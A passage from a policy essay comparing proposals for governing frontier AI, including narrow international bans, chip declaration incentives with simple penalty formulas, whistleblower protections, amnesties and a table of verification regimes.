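Koonin sees a weakness in the comparison with banks. A bank can't escape its supervisor, because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI laboratory could move abroad or publish its weights. Moving would be much harder than Koonin suggests, since most of the chips and money are in the United States. Publishing the weights would be easy, but the company would be giving its product away. A laboratory that only had to share records would have little reason to do either. The greater danger, which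 Koonin mentions in a footnote, may be that companies produce the required documents without becoming any safer.

Koonin also wants governments to protect power grids and other essential systems from AI attacks, and to learn to detect and counter hostile AI. This helps even against a model that nobody knew about, because no attacker can use a flaw that has been repaired. Scher and colleagues doubt that defense would be enough, because some attacks, such as releasing an engineered disease, may be far cheaper than protecting everyone from them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might get the new tools first. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some infrastructure runs for years or decades without software fixes.

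Koonin proposes narrow international bans on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, on using AI to design biological or chemical weapons, and on AI attacks against the systems that control nuclear weapons. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that states limit behavior when they can't separate a technology's military and civilian uses. States have agreed to a narrow ban before, in an international protocol that prohibits the use of laser weapons designed to blind people but allows other lasers. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China begin by promising not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on each other's hospitals, power grids, banks and elections.

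Some of these bans would be easier to check than others. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, so a rule on screening gives inspectors something physical to examine. A rule against designing such sequences with AI would be harder to check because there is nothing physical to examine, and a small model adapted for that purpose would leave far less evidence than the large training runs that Koonin believes nobody can monitor.

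Limits on behavior also tend to take effect only after someone has done harm. This is acceptable when the harms are small and frequent. Suppose criminals use AI for 1,000 frauds that cost $1 million each, and the authorities learn to stop them after the first 50. The loss is $50 million instead of $1 billion. But if a single attack costs $1 billion, the authorities learn from it only after the whole loss. The threat of punishment is also weak when victims may be unable to prove who was responsible. And punishment would do little to deter developers who lose control of a model by accident, since they never intended to break the rule.

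### Making it better to declare than to hide

Any of these agreements would work better if declaring were cheaper and hiding riskier. Let D be what it costs an owner to declare some chips, including the inspections and any exposed secrets. Let G be what the owner could gain from forbidden work, q the chance that the authorities discover it, and P the penalty. If the owner keeps the gain even after discovery, declaring is better when

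q × P > G + D.

Suppose G is $50 million, D is $10 million and q is 10 percent. The penalty must then be more than $600 million. If informants raise q to 30 percent and better protection of secrets cuts D to $5 million, a penalty of about $183 million is enough.

Whistleblowers make violations more likely to be discovered. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, treat retaliation as a violation, and offer asylum to informants and their families. The nuclear treaty gives informants no such protection. The United States has offered refuge to people with secret knowledge before, as in a 1992 law that reserved up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. Rewards are more controversial between states, because a government may regard them as payment for treason. The American securities regulator has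 paid informants large sums, which shows that rewards bring people forward, but not how much fraud they prevent.

Scher describes a cheaper measure, in which at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. Requiring more signatures means more people must lie to keep a project secret. American law has similarly required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts since 2002, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher expects the signed statements to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, such as a government that can choose who signs.

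Protecting trade secrets gives companies less to lose by declaring their work. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would see training code and data under supervision, the system would log what they opened, and they could not remove storage devices or data. IAEA staff already face criminal penalties for leaks, and hundreds of nuclear plants operate under the agency's inspections. Companies also need a way to prove compliance without revealing their secrets, because a company that used a right to withhold them might look guilty, as American officials feared with the bioweapons protocol.

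A grace period helps owners who would otherwise be in violation. The draft gives chip owners time to register and suggests that governments buy their chips or offer them cheap electricity in monitored facilities. In 1996 and 1997, Australia combined an amnesty with payment and collected about 650,000 newly restricted guns, though nobody knows how many owners kept theirs.

The draft doesn't pardon earlier export violations, which could be a serious gap. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are probably in China. Their serial numbers would help American investigators trace the original buyers, so the owners and their suppliers would have good reason not to register them. A pardon would let some smugglers go unpunished but get many more chips registered.

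Penalties should also rise with concealment. Someone who has already broken a rule can confess and pay a penalty C for certain, or stay silent and risk a larger one, H. Confessing is cheaper only if

C < q × H, or H ÷ C > 1 ÷ q.

If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the penalty for hiding a violation must be more than five times the penalty for disclosing it for disclosure to be the better choice. American export officials moved in this direction in 2023, when they announced that if a company deliberately failed to disclose a significant violation, they would count that against it.

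The United States has tried most of these measures together against hidden foreign bank accounts. In 2007, Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS in Switzerland, began telling American investigators how the bank helped clients avoid tax, and UBS later handed over information on thousands of accounts. From 2009, the tax authorities offered account holders who came forward a reduced penalty, initially 20 percent of the highest balance. Those whom investigators found first risked losing up to half the balance for each year of deliberate concealment. By 2018, more than 56,000 people had come forward and paid $11.1 billion. Birkenfeld eventually received a $104 million reward, but his cooperation had not protected him from going to prison for his own part in the scheme.

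Companies other than the owner keep records of chips, as they do of bank accounts, so similar measures could work well on companies and private owners. They would do much less against a government, which can't be imprisoned and can control its project's records and staff. The benefits of membership and the likely response of rivals matter more to a government than any fine.

| Proposal | What stays lawful | Who inspects | What a violator gains by hiding | What follows discovery |
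|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaty | Peaceful nuclear technology | The IAEA | A bomb | Loss of supplies; sanctions |
| Declared training runs without a cap | Any run that its owner declares | A joint US-China secretariat | Surprise; a possible lasting lead | Closer inspection; loss of market access |
| Draft halt agreement | Existing models, smaller runs, research on applications | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | A lead while rivals stand still | Loss of chips; sanctions; force as a last resort |
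| Shared limits on capability | Models below the current limit | Not settled | A stronger model than rivals may build | Not settled |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Anything rivals don't see as a bid for dominance | Intelligence services; inspectors if states agree | Protection from attack; possible dominance | Cyberattacks, then possibly bombing |
| Domestic transparency and defense | Frontier development, if companies open their records | A government body, in confidence | Freedom from scrutiny and required fixes | Orders to fix the problem, within one country |
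| Limits on behavior | Development and most uses | Mostly victims and intelligence services | Use of a banned weapon without blame | Punishment, usually after the harm |
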